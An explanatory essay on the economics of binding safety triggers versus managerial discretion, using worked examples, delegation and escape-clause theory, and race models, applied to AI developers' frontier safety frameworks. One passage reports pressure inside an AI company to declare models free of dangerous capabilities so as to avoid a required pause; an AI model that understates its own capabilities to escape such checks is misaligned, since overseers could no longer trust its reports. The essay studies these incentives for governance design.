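# Binding Safety Triggers and Managerial Flexibility under Competition

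## What a binding trigger takes from a manager, and what it protects against

A safety trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action when a stated condition is observed. If the air at the launch pad is colder than a set limit, the launch is postponed. If a volunteer in a vaccine trial falls gravely ill and nobody can say why, the investigators stop giving doses until the illness is explained. Airlines, lenders and hospitals also use such rules, and developers of artificial intelligence have begun to write them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a fairly detailed framework that calls for strong and possibly costly protections when a new model has dangerous abilities.

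A strict trigger takes a decision away from the person who will know the most when it has to be made. The manager running the launch or the trial sees facts that the people who wrote the rule could not see, and she is not allowed to act on them. Her objection is stronger when rivals are moving, because they get ahead during every week of a needless pause. Defenders of strict rules reply that they distrust her incentives, not her knowledge. They argue that her firm gains from continuing and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and that the rule is meant for the moment when continuing looks most attractive to her. Which argument is stronger in a given case depends on a few quantities.

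### The terms

Under the outdoor sports lightning rule in *Atypical Dermal Findings in a Patient Following a Lightning Strike Injury*, a medical case report, an activity may resume once nobody has detected lightning within 15 miles for at least 30 minutes. Anyone with a detector can check this, so nobody has to judge how threatening the sky looks. Clubs need to settle such rules before the season starts because referees, coaches and athletes can act consistently in an emergency only if they already know when to interrupt or abandon play, as *Physical Activity, Climate Change and Health* points out. In AI policy, the triggering condition is often called a tripwire. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it as a capability that makes additional protections necessary once a model has it.

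A trigger is binding if the manager it constrains cannot waive or rewrite it alone when it fires. Waiving a trigger means deciding not to apply it in a particular case after it has fired. If a club has a rule for stopping matches during lightning, but a coach whose team is a goal behind can restart the match on his own, the rule is only advice. Most of the AI frameworks leave similar discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of them, found that most describe pauses in phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that the company's executives typically make the final decision.

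A power to rewrite the rule has the same effect as a power to waive it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revised its framework to remove what many readers had taken for a promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the redrafting, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A commenter on that essay objected that a company has committed itself to nothing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

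Even a binding trigger needs somebody who can lift the pause. The trigger holder is the person or body that decides whether the condition is met and whether to grant a waiver. In Michigan school soccer, a player with a concussion may return to full play only with written clearance from a physician, osteopath, nurse practitioner or physician assistant, according to *Association of Sex With Adolescent Soccer Concussion Incidence and Characteristics*. The coach cannot clear the player, even if he wants the player back for the next match.

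Discretion is the manager's freedom to choose the action after seeing the facts, as when the referee looks at the sky and the radar and then decides. In *Rules versus Discretion*, a paper on central banks, the economist Robert Barro (1984) defined the word more precisely. Under discretion, he wrote, a person promises only to do whatever will best serve his objectives later on. He added that such promises are easy to enforce.

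Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of now. Travellers pay for it when they buy a refundable ticket.

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires without real danger, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. Frequent false alarms do not prove that the trigger was set badly. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) calculates that a full protective response is worth making whenever the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of danger, exceeds the loss from responding. An animal that can avoid a 10,000-calorie loss by using 100 calories to flee should run from any noise with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a lion. Up to 99 of every 100 flights may then be unnecessary, even though the animal is right to run each time.

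### Why a manager would want to be free

The argument against binding triggers begins with the new information that arrives between when someone writes the rule and when the trigger fires. This gap matters a good deal in AI. Anthropic (2026) described its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist when the company wrote it and that could emerge rapidly.

A manager who can decide later can use what she learns in the meantime. *Real Options*, Trigeorgis's primer on valuing investments by the choices they leave open, gives the example of an oil project that costs $104 million. In a year it will be worth $180 million if the oil price rises and $60 million if it falls, with even odds. Discounted at 20 per cent, the average of the two is worth $100 million today, so a company that must commit now loses $4 million. A company whose lease lets it wait a year builds only if the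 price rises. If the outlay is still $104 million, it has an even chance of gaining $76 million and otherwise doesn't build. The two companies differ only in when they must decide. Trigeorgis therefore values a project as its worth under a fixed plan plus the worth of the options that active management keeps open.

A binding trigger removes such options in the cases it covers. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026), a paper on whether the founder of a charitable foundation should fix its lifespan in advance, states this loss as a lemma. Open-ended discretion is never worse than a fixed requirement to continue if one decision-maker with the right aims chooses both how much to invest and, later, whether to stop, and if nobody else's decisions depend on the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to a fixed requirement to pause. A free manager can do anything a bound manager can, so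 she can follow the rule where it is right and depart from it where it is wrong. The lemma assumes a faithful manager, meaning one who weighs all the harm a decision may cause and not only the part her firm bears.

A binding trigger takes more from a manager whose firm has rivals. If a firm with no competitors pauses for a month, it loses only that month. A firm in a race also loses whatever ground its rivals gain during the pause, and this extra loss is competitive pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raised this problem in 2025, saying that a fixed threshold could disadvantage a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

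He also describes harms that do not appear in a schedule. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable will do what it says and forget its purpose. The people who do the compliance work are often the ones most concerned with safety, and the rule may keep them from working on larger dangers. And if a requirement hurts the business a lot but reduces risk only slightly, it can turn colleagues and the public against safety measures in general. On his account, whether a rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder or the right one depends on how well its authors foresaw the future. This objection is therefore stronger against triggers that require more foresight. The lightning rule requires very little, because lightning next summer will be much like lightning last summer.

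### Why others would want to tie her hands

The lemma holds for a faithful manager, but a firm's incentives do not reliably produce one. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gives two reasons the threat of damages may not make a firm careful enough. The firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and its victims may never sue. A company with assets of $60 million cannot lose more than $60 million, however large the disaster, so its calculations leave out any harm to outsiders beyond that amount.

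Timing makes the problem worse. The manager loses nothing on the day she promises to pause, but when the trigger fires, the product is ready and customers are waiting. The loss from delay is immediate and certain, while the harm from continuing is only probable and would fall mostly on other people. She is therefore most tempted to continue just when the rule is meant to stop her. Competition strengthens the temptation because it increases the loss from delay without increasing the firm's share of the harm.

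Karnofsky, who opposes binding pause commitments, gives first-hand evidence of this pressure. He writes that at Anthropic there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by an AI governance research institute, lists the same incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy.

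Karnofsky treats the pressure as a reason to drop the pause commitment, and he has a point, because people report a danger more honestly when the report doesn't shut down their project. But the pressure comes from what the firm would lose by pausing, and a manager with full discretion faces the same loss. She can report the danger candidly and still carry on. His account is a stronger argument against letting the firm's own staff decide whether the trigger has been met than against having a trigger.

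If a binding trigger allows exceptions, a manager may again give in to the pressure it was meant to protect against. Barro noted that outsiders easily confuse a genuine contingency with cheating, and that a policymaker who has broken a rule will tend to blame an emergency. He concluded that exceptions should cover only well-defined events, such as major wars, even if that means losing some useful flexibility.

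Barro's paper also shows how a faithful manager can gain from being bound. Barro writes that participants in the older debate saw no reason to deny flexibility to an intelligent and well-meaning policymaker. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott changed that view in 1977 by asking how other people respond to what they expect the policymaker to do. For example, a government that cared only about public welfare would cancel every old patent, since those inventions already exist, and go on issuing new ones. Inventors would see this coming and invent less. The lemma about foundations excludes such cases by assuming that nobody else's decisions depend on the arrangement. Safety triggers do not always meet that assumption, because customers, regulators and rivals may behave differently towards a firm that has to pause.

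Neither argument is decisive in every case. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares rules set by a regulator with the threat of damages. Rules lead to the wrong level of care because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and the threat of damages does so because firms avoid paying for some of the harm they cause. Either can work better than the other, but some combination usually works better than either alone.

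### One alarm in numbers

Suppose a trigger has just fired, and 30 per cent of such alarms are real. Continuing past a real danger would do $400 million of harm. Pausing would prevent that harm and cost the firm $40 million.

A binding trigger pauses the work at every alarm, which costs 40 each time. A faithful manager who learns whether the danger is real before she chooses pauses only when it is, which costs an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 per alarm. The difference, 28, is the cost of being bound, and it comes from pausing at the 70 per cent of alarms that are false.

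Of the total loss of 40 under the binding trigger, only 28 counts against making it binding. The manager would have stopped at the real alarms without any rule, so she would have lost the other 12 to pausing anyway.

The difference of 28 depends entirely on what the manager learns after the alarm. By Nesse's rule, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 40/400, or 10 per cent, and here the chance is 30 per cent. A faithful manager who knows only that the alarm has sounded will therefore pause every time, as the trigger requires, so being bound adds nothing to her losses. If she can recognise half of the false alarms and never dismisses a real one, she pauses at 65 per cent of alarms and her average loss is 26 per alarm, 14 less than under the trigger. But each real danger she dismisses causes a loss of 400 instead of 40. If she recognises every false alarm but also dismisses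 26 per cent of the real ones, her average loss is about the same as under the trigger.

A different manager might work for a firm that bears only 60 of the 400. She too learns whether the danger is real. If it is, she compares 40 with 60 and pauses. If it is not, she continues. The faithful manager would do the same, and the average cost is 12, compared with 40 under the trigger. But she acts this way only because she learns whether the danger is real. If she knew only that an alarm is real 30 per cent of the time, she would compare 40 with 0.3 × 60 = 18 and continue every time, at an average cost to everyone of 120.

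Suppose rivals raise the cost of a pause to 80. The trigger then costs 80 per alarm, while a faithful manager, who pauses only when the danger is real, costs 0.3 × 80 = 24. The cost of being bound doubles to 56, so managers who complain that binding triggers hurt more in a race are right. But a manager whose firm bears only 60 of the harm will now continue even when she knows the danger is real, because pausing would cost the firm 80. Discretion then costs 0.3 × 400 = 120, so the higher cost of a pause has also made discretion a worse choice than the trigger.

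| Average cost per alarm | Pause costs 40 | Pause costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding trigger | 40 | 80 |
| Faithful manager who learns the truth | 12 | 24 |
| Cost of being bound | 28 | 56 |
| Informed manager whose firm bears 60 of the 400 | 12 | 120 |

With these figures, the trigger beats the manager whose firm bears 60 only when a pause costs between 60 and 120. Below 60, she pauses for real dangers on her own. Above 120, the trigger, including its false alarms, costs more than never pausing. Heavy competitive pressure can therefore make a crude trigger worse than never pausing, even where nobody trusts the manager. People who want to keep the trigger then have to reduce its false alarms, for instance by requiring an outside check before a pause begins.

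The figure of 80 is the firm's own loss. If the extra 40 is sales that move to a rival, the rival gains what the firm loses. Society's total loss is then still 40 from the pause and 28 from being bound, but the manager's temptation is as strong as if society lost the whole 80. The comparison becomes 40 for the trigger against 120 for discretion, which makes the case for the trigger much stronger than the table suggests. The case is weaker if the rival that pulls ahead is careless, because the pause then creates a danger of its own. Anthropic relied on this possibility in 2026 when, according to GovAI's summary, it argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Whether a pause shifts sales or danger depends on the particular market.

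### What a real case would have to supply

Repeating this calculation for an actual launch or trial requires knowing what share of alarms were real, how much harm continuing would have done, and how much of that harm the firm would have borne. It also requires the cost of the pause, the part of that cost caused by rivals, and an estimate of how much of that part was a transfer to them. Finally, it requires knowing what the manager could have found out between the alarm and the decision, and how far she could have relied on it.

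The length of a pause is often public, and the firm's accounts may show what it cost. The share of alarms that are real is much harder to establish, because obeying a trigger prevents people from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If managers delay a launch, nobody finds out whether the rocket would have failed. Waived alarms provide better evidence, since the work continued and its outcome could be observed. But well-meaning managers waive the alarms they believe are false, so the waived alarms are a poor guide to the rest.

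For dangers without precedent, people dispute even the rough size of the numbers. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a randomised trial. In a case like that, the 30 per cent and the 400 in the example are both guesses, and a small change in either can change whether a pause was worthwhile.

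A fair estimate of what a trigger takes from a manager has to rest on what she knew, or could have learned, on the day she had to decide. This is the part of the estimate that hindsight distorts most. Once an alarm has turned out to be false, it is easy to believe that she would have known it was false, and so to blame the trigger for the whole pause.

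## When theory favours a rule, a limit or an escape clause

Economists treat the conflict between a manager and people who distrust her as a delegation problem. For example, a board must leave a decision to a manager who will know more than it does when she makes the decision, but who is biased in one direction. In the standard model, the board cannot use pay to reduce her bias. It can only decide in advance which actions to allow, which may be all of them, only one, or some range in between.

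Economists first studied the two parts of this problem, the decision-maker's bias and their better information, separately. Kydland and Prescott (1977) studied the bias. Economists call their problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance is not the one its maker wants to follow later, as when a government is tempted to cancel old patents. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, a strict rule solves the problem without any drawback. Orphanides (1999) gave a central bank the same problem but assumed that discretion also had some benefit, and found that a rule was then best only in certain circumstances. Holmström (1977, 1984) started with the information, asking which actions one person should leave open to another who knows more and wants something different.

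*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) combines the two problems in a model of a person saving for later. She will learn privately how badly she needs money now, but she will also be tempted to overspend. She should give up all later choice if she faced only the temptation, and keep all of it if she expected only the information. When she faces both, the best arrangement always has her spend the same amount at every level of need above some point. If she could spend more when her need was greatest, temptation would take her past anything she would have approved in advance for any level of need, so the extra freedom would do only harm. The paper applies the same reasoning to spending caps for governments that value public spending more than their citizens do.

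### A limit with freedom beneath it

Suppose a manager chooses the speed of a risky project. The right speed, counting all the harm the project may do, lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The manager knows the right speed exactly, but the board never learns it. Her firm bears only part of the harm, so she wants to exceed the right speed by an amount b. The loss is the square of the gap between the actual speed and the right one, so an error twice as large does four times the damage.

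A manager with full discretion always goes b too fast, so the loss is b². If the board fixes a single speed in advance, its best choice is 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12.

The board can also set a cap at 1 − b and let her choose freely below it. When the right speed is under 1 − 2b, she picks her own speed and the loss is b², as before. When it is higher, the cap holds her at 1 − b. Her error then runs from b too fast to b too slow, and its square averages b²/3. The average loss over all cases is

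(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

The formula holds for any b up to 1/2.

| Manager's bias b | Full discretion | Best fixed speed | Cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.3 the two extremes do about equally badly, and the cap, which is then 0.7, cuts the loss by more than a third. If the manager wants to go faster than 0.7, the board learns only that the right speed is between 0.4 and 1. Its best guess is the midpoint, 0.7, so it has no reason to let her exceed the cap. Because she slows down by herself when the right speed is low, the board can set the cap for the urgent cases alone. A single fixed speed has to cover every case, so the board sets it at 0.5. In the urgent cases the average loss is 0.03 under the cap and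 0.07 under the fixed speed.

The best cap falls as the bias grows, until at b = 0.5 the manager has no freedom left. Competition can move the cap either way. Sales that merely pass to a rival increase b, so the board should tighten the cap. But if a careless rival might take the lead, the right speed itself is higher, and the board should loosen the cap. Managers will describe both situations in much the same way.

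Unlike this speed limit, which doesn't depend on anything the board observes, a safety trigger lowers the permitted speed to zero when a public sign of danger appears. That extra information helps, but the board has no choice after the trigger fires, so a false alarm causes as much loss as a real one.

A simple limit is not always the best rule, even without a trigger. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, use a general condition for a limit to be best, taken from earlier work by Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell. With squared losses, the condition has two requirements. In the range where the manager is free, the frequency of right speeds must not fall at a proportional rate of more than 1/b as speed rises. In the range where the limit binds, the right speeds above any given point must exceed that point by no more than b on average, with equality where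 the limit starts to bind. When all right speeds are equally likely, those above x exceed it by (1 − x)/2 on average. This equals b at x = 1 − 2b, where the manager wants 1 − b, so the cap is 1 − b.

The condition fails when circumstances fall into separate clusters. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example with a bias of 0.1 and two equally likely cases, in which the right actions are 0.4 and 0.9. The board does best to permit only those two actions. In the first case the manager would like 0.5 but chooses 0.4, because 0.9 is further from what she wants. In the second she would like 1.0 and chooses 0.9, so she takes the right action in both cases. No cap achieves this, because a cap high enough to allow 0.9 in the second case also allows 0.5 in the first. Projects that can only run normally or stop may be closer to this example than to the smooth one.

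### Exceptions at a price

The cap of 0.7 does badly when the right speed is 1, and a plain trigger does badly at every false alarm. An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that lifts the rule under stated conditions. Susanne Lohmann (1992) studied one that anybody willing to accept a loss may invoke. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too little when output falls. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss him, at some loss to itself. Dismissal is worth that loss only after an extreme shock, so the banker follows his own preferred policy after ordinary shocks and yields to the government after extreme ones, knowing that it would otherwise dismiss him.

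Charging a fee for exceptions would also change the outcome in the alarm example, where 30 per cent of alarms are real and continuing past a real danger does 400 of harm (all amounts are in millions of dollars). Under high competitive pressure, a pause costs 80. Suppose the manager knows whether an alarm is real, her firm bears only 60 of the harm, and she may waive the pause if the firm pays a fee. Before the fee, a waiver gains the firm 80 at a false alarm but only 80 − 60 = 20 at a real one, so any fee between 20 and 80 will make her waive the pause for false alarms and obey the real ones. If the fee goes to the public, the average cost per alarm is 0.3 × 80 = 24, the same as with a faithful manager. If the firm pays the fee in wasted effort, a fee of just over 20 adds about 0.7 × 20 = 14, for a total of about 38.

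The fee works only because a disaster would also harm the firm. If the firm bore none of the harm, a waiver would be worth 80 to it whether the alarm was real or false, so no fee could deter waivers of real alarms while still allowing waivers of false ones. The manager must also be able to tell real alarms from false ones, or she will treat them all alike. And whoever sets the fee has to know roughly what a pause costs. If rivals raise that cost to 110, waiving a real alarm gains the firm 50, and a fee of 30 no longer stops the manager from doing it.

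An exit that is easy to take can also create pressure to take it. Traders who expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate will sell its currency, which makes the rate more expensive to defend. Investors who expect a waiver may likewise make plans that leave the manager little choice but to grant it.

### Exceptions after a check

Halac and Yared replace the fee with an audit. Their rule lets the manager choose any action up to a limit. If circumstances justify going far enough above the limit, she may request an audit, which is costly but reveals the truth, and the board then assigns her the right action. If the audit shows that her case was too weak to justify it, the board punishes her. Halac and Yared prove that this rule is the best possible when audits are cheap enough. The journal version, *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020), reports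 the same result.

When checks add little loss, the best ordinary limit also changes. In the speed example with b = 0.3, suppose each check adds 0.04 to the loss. Among rules of this form, the best one sets the limit at 0.2 and checks every case in which the right speed is above 0.4. The average loss is 0.005 from the unchecked cases and 0.024 from the checks, for a total of 0.029, a little over half the loss under the best plain cap. The limit drops from 0.7 to 0.2 because the urgent cases no longer depend on it. A manager who asks for an escape clause should therefore expect a stricter trigger in return, and may still be better off.

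Many institutions already work this way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how World Trade Organization members set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but must verify their circumstances before exceeding it. Halac and Yared mention division managers who document a project to get more than their budget, and governments that may break a deficit limit in an emergency. Until 2010, Germany's fiscal rule allowed the government to exceed its limit for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later wording refers to natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both the exception and a plan for repaying the excess. Narrow wording has limits, though, and in a separate paper on fiscal rules Halac and Yared accept that no constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock.

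In the alarm example, suppose an outside body can check each alarm at a cost of 5, including the cost of any delay, and lifts the pause if the alarm is false. At high pressure, the average cost per alarm is then 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 29, compared with 80 for the plain trigger and 120 for a waiver the manager can grant herself.

| Average cost per alarm | Pause costs 40 | Pause costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain binding trigger | 40 | 80 |
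| Waiver the manager grants herself (firm bears 60 of the 400) | 12 | 120 |
| Waiver after an outside check costing 5 | 17 | 29 |
| Faithful manager who learns the truth | 12 | 24 |

At high pressure, the check reduces the loss from being bound from 56 to 5. It would be worth having at any price below 56, the loss from needless pauses under the plain trigger. At low pressure, the same check is slightly wasteful if the manager knows the truth, because she would have paused for the real dangers anyway. Outside checks are therefore most valuable at high pressure, when managers object most to being bound.

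The average cost falls a little further, to 27.5, if the manager asks for a check only when she believes the alarm is false, because the board then pays for checks on only 70 per cent of alarms. Halac and Yared show that checking every case is never the best policy, however cheap the checks are. But a manager will hold back weak requests only if she loses something by making them. Halac and Yared also consider a board that is unwilling to punish her once it knows the truth and simply assigns the right action. Any manager can then secure that action by asking for a check, so the board may want her to pay part of the audit's cost. A limit with an escape clause is still the best rule for such a board whenever audits are worth using.

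If audits are moderately expensive, a board that can commit in advance to any policy may do better by auditing only medium-sized requests and approving the largest without an audit. This saves money while still discouraging managers with small needs from exaggerating. But the board must then reward managers for accepting an audit by allowing them more than the audit found to be right, which a safety board seems unlikely to do when deciding on a launch.

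### When nobody knows how often the danger is real

The cap of 0.7 depends on the assumption that every right speed is equally likely, and the alarm example depends on the figure of 30 per cent. People who write a trigger for a new technology have no record of such frequencies. Two papers from 2026 examine what a board should do when it does not know them.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a board that knows only that the right action lies between 0 and 1, and that judges a rule by its worst-case loss. Without randomising over rules, the board can guarantee a loss no greater than b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. At b = 0.3 that is 0.090, which full discretion already achieves. The cap of 0.7 gives the same guarantee, since the action taken is never more than 0.3 from the right one. The cap is therefore no worse than full discretion in the worst case, but its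 advantage depends entirely on knowing something about how often each action is right.

A lottery over which actions the manager may take does better than a fixed set of permitted actions. He and colleagues explain that if an action is always available, the manager may choose it in a situation where it is wrong by the full amount of her bias. If it is only sometimes available, the average loss is smaller. In their example, the bias is 1/2. The board fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the manager choose freely between 1/2 and 1. This lowers the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

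Their best rule always allows a low default action and never allows the actions just above it. Above that forbidden band, the manager can choose freely within limits that the board draws at random, though sometimes the draw leaves only the default. The forbidden band stops the manager from going slightly above the default whenever she likes, so she departs from the default only when the case for doing so is strong. At b = 0.3, this rule lowers the worst-case loss by a tenth, from 0.090 to about 0.081. At b = 0.5, it lowers the worst-case loss by about a third.

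Jia assumes that the board also knows the average of the manager's private information. If that average exceeds her bias, the best rule is a cap drawn at random and announced before she chooses. It beats every fixed cap because the worst circumstances for one cap are not the worst for another. The larger her bias, the lower and more variable the caps should be.

Neither paper makes a strong case for deciding a launch by lottery. The gain is small unless the bias is large, and outsiders could easily see whether the board granted a request but would have trouble confirming that it had honoured the stated probability. Halac and Yared raise this difficulty about random audits. The forbidden band may be more useful for safety triggers. A firm whose trigger has fired could either stay paused or make a full case for resuming, but could not continue on a slightly smaller scale in the meantime.

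### Where the models break down

All these models assume that the manager knows the truth. In the 2026 papers, the board doesn't know the frequencies but the manager still does, and in Halac and Yared's model an auditor can discover whatever she knows. But nobody knows the truth about some new dangers, such as the model risk that Anthropic could not settle. A check may then give no answer, and Halac and Yared note that a rule for imperfect audits has to specify what happens in that case.

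In the alarm example, suppose half of all checks are inconclusive. The average cost at high pressure then rises from 29 to 57 if the pause continues after an inconclusive check, and to 77 if work resumes. With these figures, the side that wants to resume should bear the burden of proof. If every check were inconclusive, continuing the pause would bring the average cost to 85, which is the cost of the plain trigger plus the fee for a useless check.

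A checker can also make mistakes, and each real danger it wrongly clears costs 400 instead of 80. If it misses one real danger in ten, the average cost rises to about 39, and it could miss half of them before the plain trigger became the better choice. But if a disaster would cost 4,000, a checker that missed more than about 4 per cent of real dangers would be worse than the plain trigger. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold approximately when audits are accurate enough. They say a very inaccurate audit amounts to burning money, like the wasteful version of the fee.

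Dishonest checkers are harder to allow for, because their errors all favour the firm. At high pressure the firm gains 20 each time someone clears a real danger, so it can afford to pay for clearance or switch to a more lenient checker. If the checker clears everything, the average cost is 125, slightly more than if the manager had granted her own waivers. An AI developer whose executives judge their own exceptions saves the cost of the check but has the same problem.

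The models fit irreversible disasters least well. In the speed example, no error can cause a loss greater than 1, and good and bad outcomes average out over many decisions. A firm that destroys itself, or kills people, does not get those later decisions. Halac and Yared's board keeps managers honest by threatening to punish them after an audit, but nobody can punish a firm that no longer exists. This is a reason to require a check before the pause is lifted instead of relying on damages afterwards. Irreversibility also means that option value can favour a binding trigger. The manager loses the option to continue today, but a paused project can usually resume next month, while a disaster removes the choice permanently.

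## How rivals change the value of waiting and of commitment

So far, the alarm example has treated competition only as an increase in the cost of a pause, from $40 million to $80 million. That cost depends on what rivals do while a firm waits, which the firm can sometimes influence. A firm with no rivals is a useful starting point because it can wait for purely commercial reasons.

### A firm alone

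Suppose a firm may build a plant at a fixed cost whenever it likes, but cannot undo the decision. The plant's value rises and falls at random. Once built, it earns a yearly income, which the firm gives up for as long as it waits. In the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) show that the firm should build only when the plant's value reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost. The number β depends on the interest rate r, on the payout rate (the yearly income as a share of the plant's value) and on the volatility σ, which measures how widely the value swings in a year. If the interest rate and the payout rate are equal,

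β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²).

In the textbook case, both rates are 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. Then 2r/σ² = 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β = 2, and the firm waits until the plant is worth twice its cost. If volatility doubles to 40 per cent, the firm waits until the plant is worth 3.7 times its cost.

Suppose the plant costs $100 million and is now worth $150 million. Building today would gain the firm $50 million, but with β = 2 the right to build later is worth $56 million, so the firm waits. A rule requiring it to wait would cost it nothing. Even at $200 million, when the firm wants to build, a month's forced delay costs at most about $0.3 million, because the firm loses $0.67 million of income but saves $0.33 million of interest on the unspent money. Stopping work already under way costs more, because staff and equipment stand idle, but the firm does not lose its market during the pause.

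### What rivals do to the option to wait

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied two firms that can adopt a technology whose price is falling. Both would like to wait for a lower price, but the first to adopt takes profit from the other. If one firm plans to adopt on a certain day, the other gains by adopting just before that day. The first adoption therefore moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when the advantage of adopting first is small, both firms may wait and adopt late together.

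*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the argument to AI models that improve with development time. The paper is a preliminary preprint and has not been peer reviewed. In one case, a firm with no rival would release its model at half the best attainable quality. With two firms, if the first to release takes 60 per cent of the market, releasing first becomes worthwhile at only 21 per cent of the best attainable quality. Both firms then earn the same amount, a fifth less than if they had both waited and split the market.

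The option to wait is worth even less when there are more competitors. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, models firms choosing when to add capacity as demand fluctuates. If a firm waits for demand to rise, its rivals' expansion holds down the price it was waiting for. With many firms, each invests once a project is worth barely more than it costs, whereas the textbook firm waits until it is worth twice its cost.

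Competition changes what a manager loses under a binding pause. In a crowded market, she would go ahead with a project almost as soon as it broke even, so she makes little use of her freedom to wait and see. A rule that forces her to wait therefore takes away less of that freedom than it seems to. But she loses more market position, because her rivals take customers she would have had. If the rule also binds her rivals, she keeps her position. It may even restore the freedom to wait that competition had removed, since all the firms can then find out whether the product is safe before they sell it.

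The effect of a required wait also depends on its form. Qi compares a minimum quality standard with a fixed waiting period between announcing a model and releasing it. The standard can produce the best release date. Under the waiting period, firms announce earlier by the length of the wait, so they release a worse model on the same date as before. (If the wait is longer than their planned development time, they announce at once.) Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, so a pause during which engineers keep repairing the model would not have the same effect.

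### Why tying one's own hands can pay

A firm can also gain from giving up flexibility if doing so changes what its rivals do. Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. The army gains only because the enemy knows it cannot retreat, so a secret or reversible commitment would not deter the enemy.

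*Pre-commitment and Flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) weighs this gain against the loss of information. In a simple version, two firms with no production costs sell the same good, and the price is the level of demand minus their combined output. Demand averages 12, but neither firm knows its level in advance. If both firms choose their output after seeing demand, each earns an average of 16 plus one ninth of the variance of demand. If one firm commits to an output of 6 before seeing demand, its rival cuts its average output from 4 to 3, and the committed firm earns an average of 18. Commitment is therefore more profitable only when the variance is below 18, meaning that demand typically differs from its average by less than about a third.

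The commitment in this example is to produce *more*. If the firm committed itself to an output of 3, its rival would expand to 4.5 and profit from the firm's restraint. A promise to pause resembles a commitment to produce less, so Schelling's argument does not automatically support it. Such a promise helps the firm only if rivals respond by holding back too, which they have little reason to do in an ordinary market. They may have a reason if a disaster would ruin all of them.

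### When one disaster would ruin every firm

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) started the formal study of such races with *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger increases when there are more teams or more hostility between them, and it can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But each team decides only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down.

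*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur at some hazard rate, or chance per unit of time. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

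Suppose that advancing raises a firm's profit by 5 per cent a month. If the hazard rate is 3 per cent a month, a firm whose rival has stopped will carry on alone, because the extra profit outweighs the danger. If the hazard rate is 8 per cent, it will stop too. Each firm can therefore work out that once the hazard rate exceeds the growth in profit, stopping will lead its rival to stop as well. When stops are visible at once, both firms will stop no later than that point.

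The result weakens if a rival is slow to learn of a stop, because the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until the rival finds out. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with time measured in years, racing firms can expect a disaster after about a year. Endless racing can still be an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm wants to change alone), but only if the rival takes more than 15 years on average to discover a stop. The hazard is so high that stopping is better than racing on, even if the rival responds slowly and at an uncertain time.

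Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 per cent | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9 to 17 per cent | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
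| Above about 17 per cent | Stopping together remains possible, and endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely |

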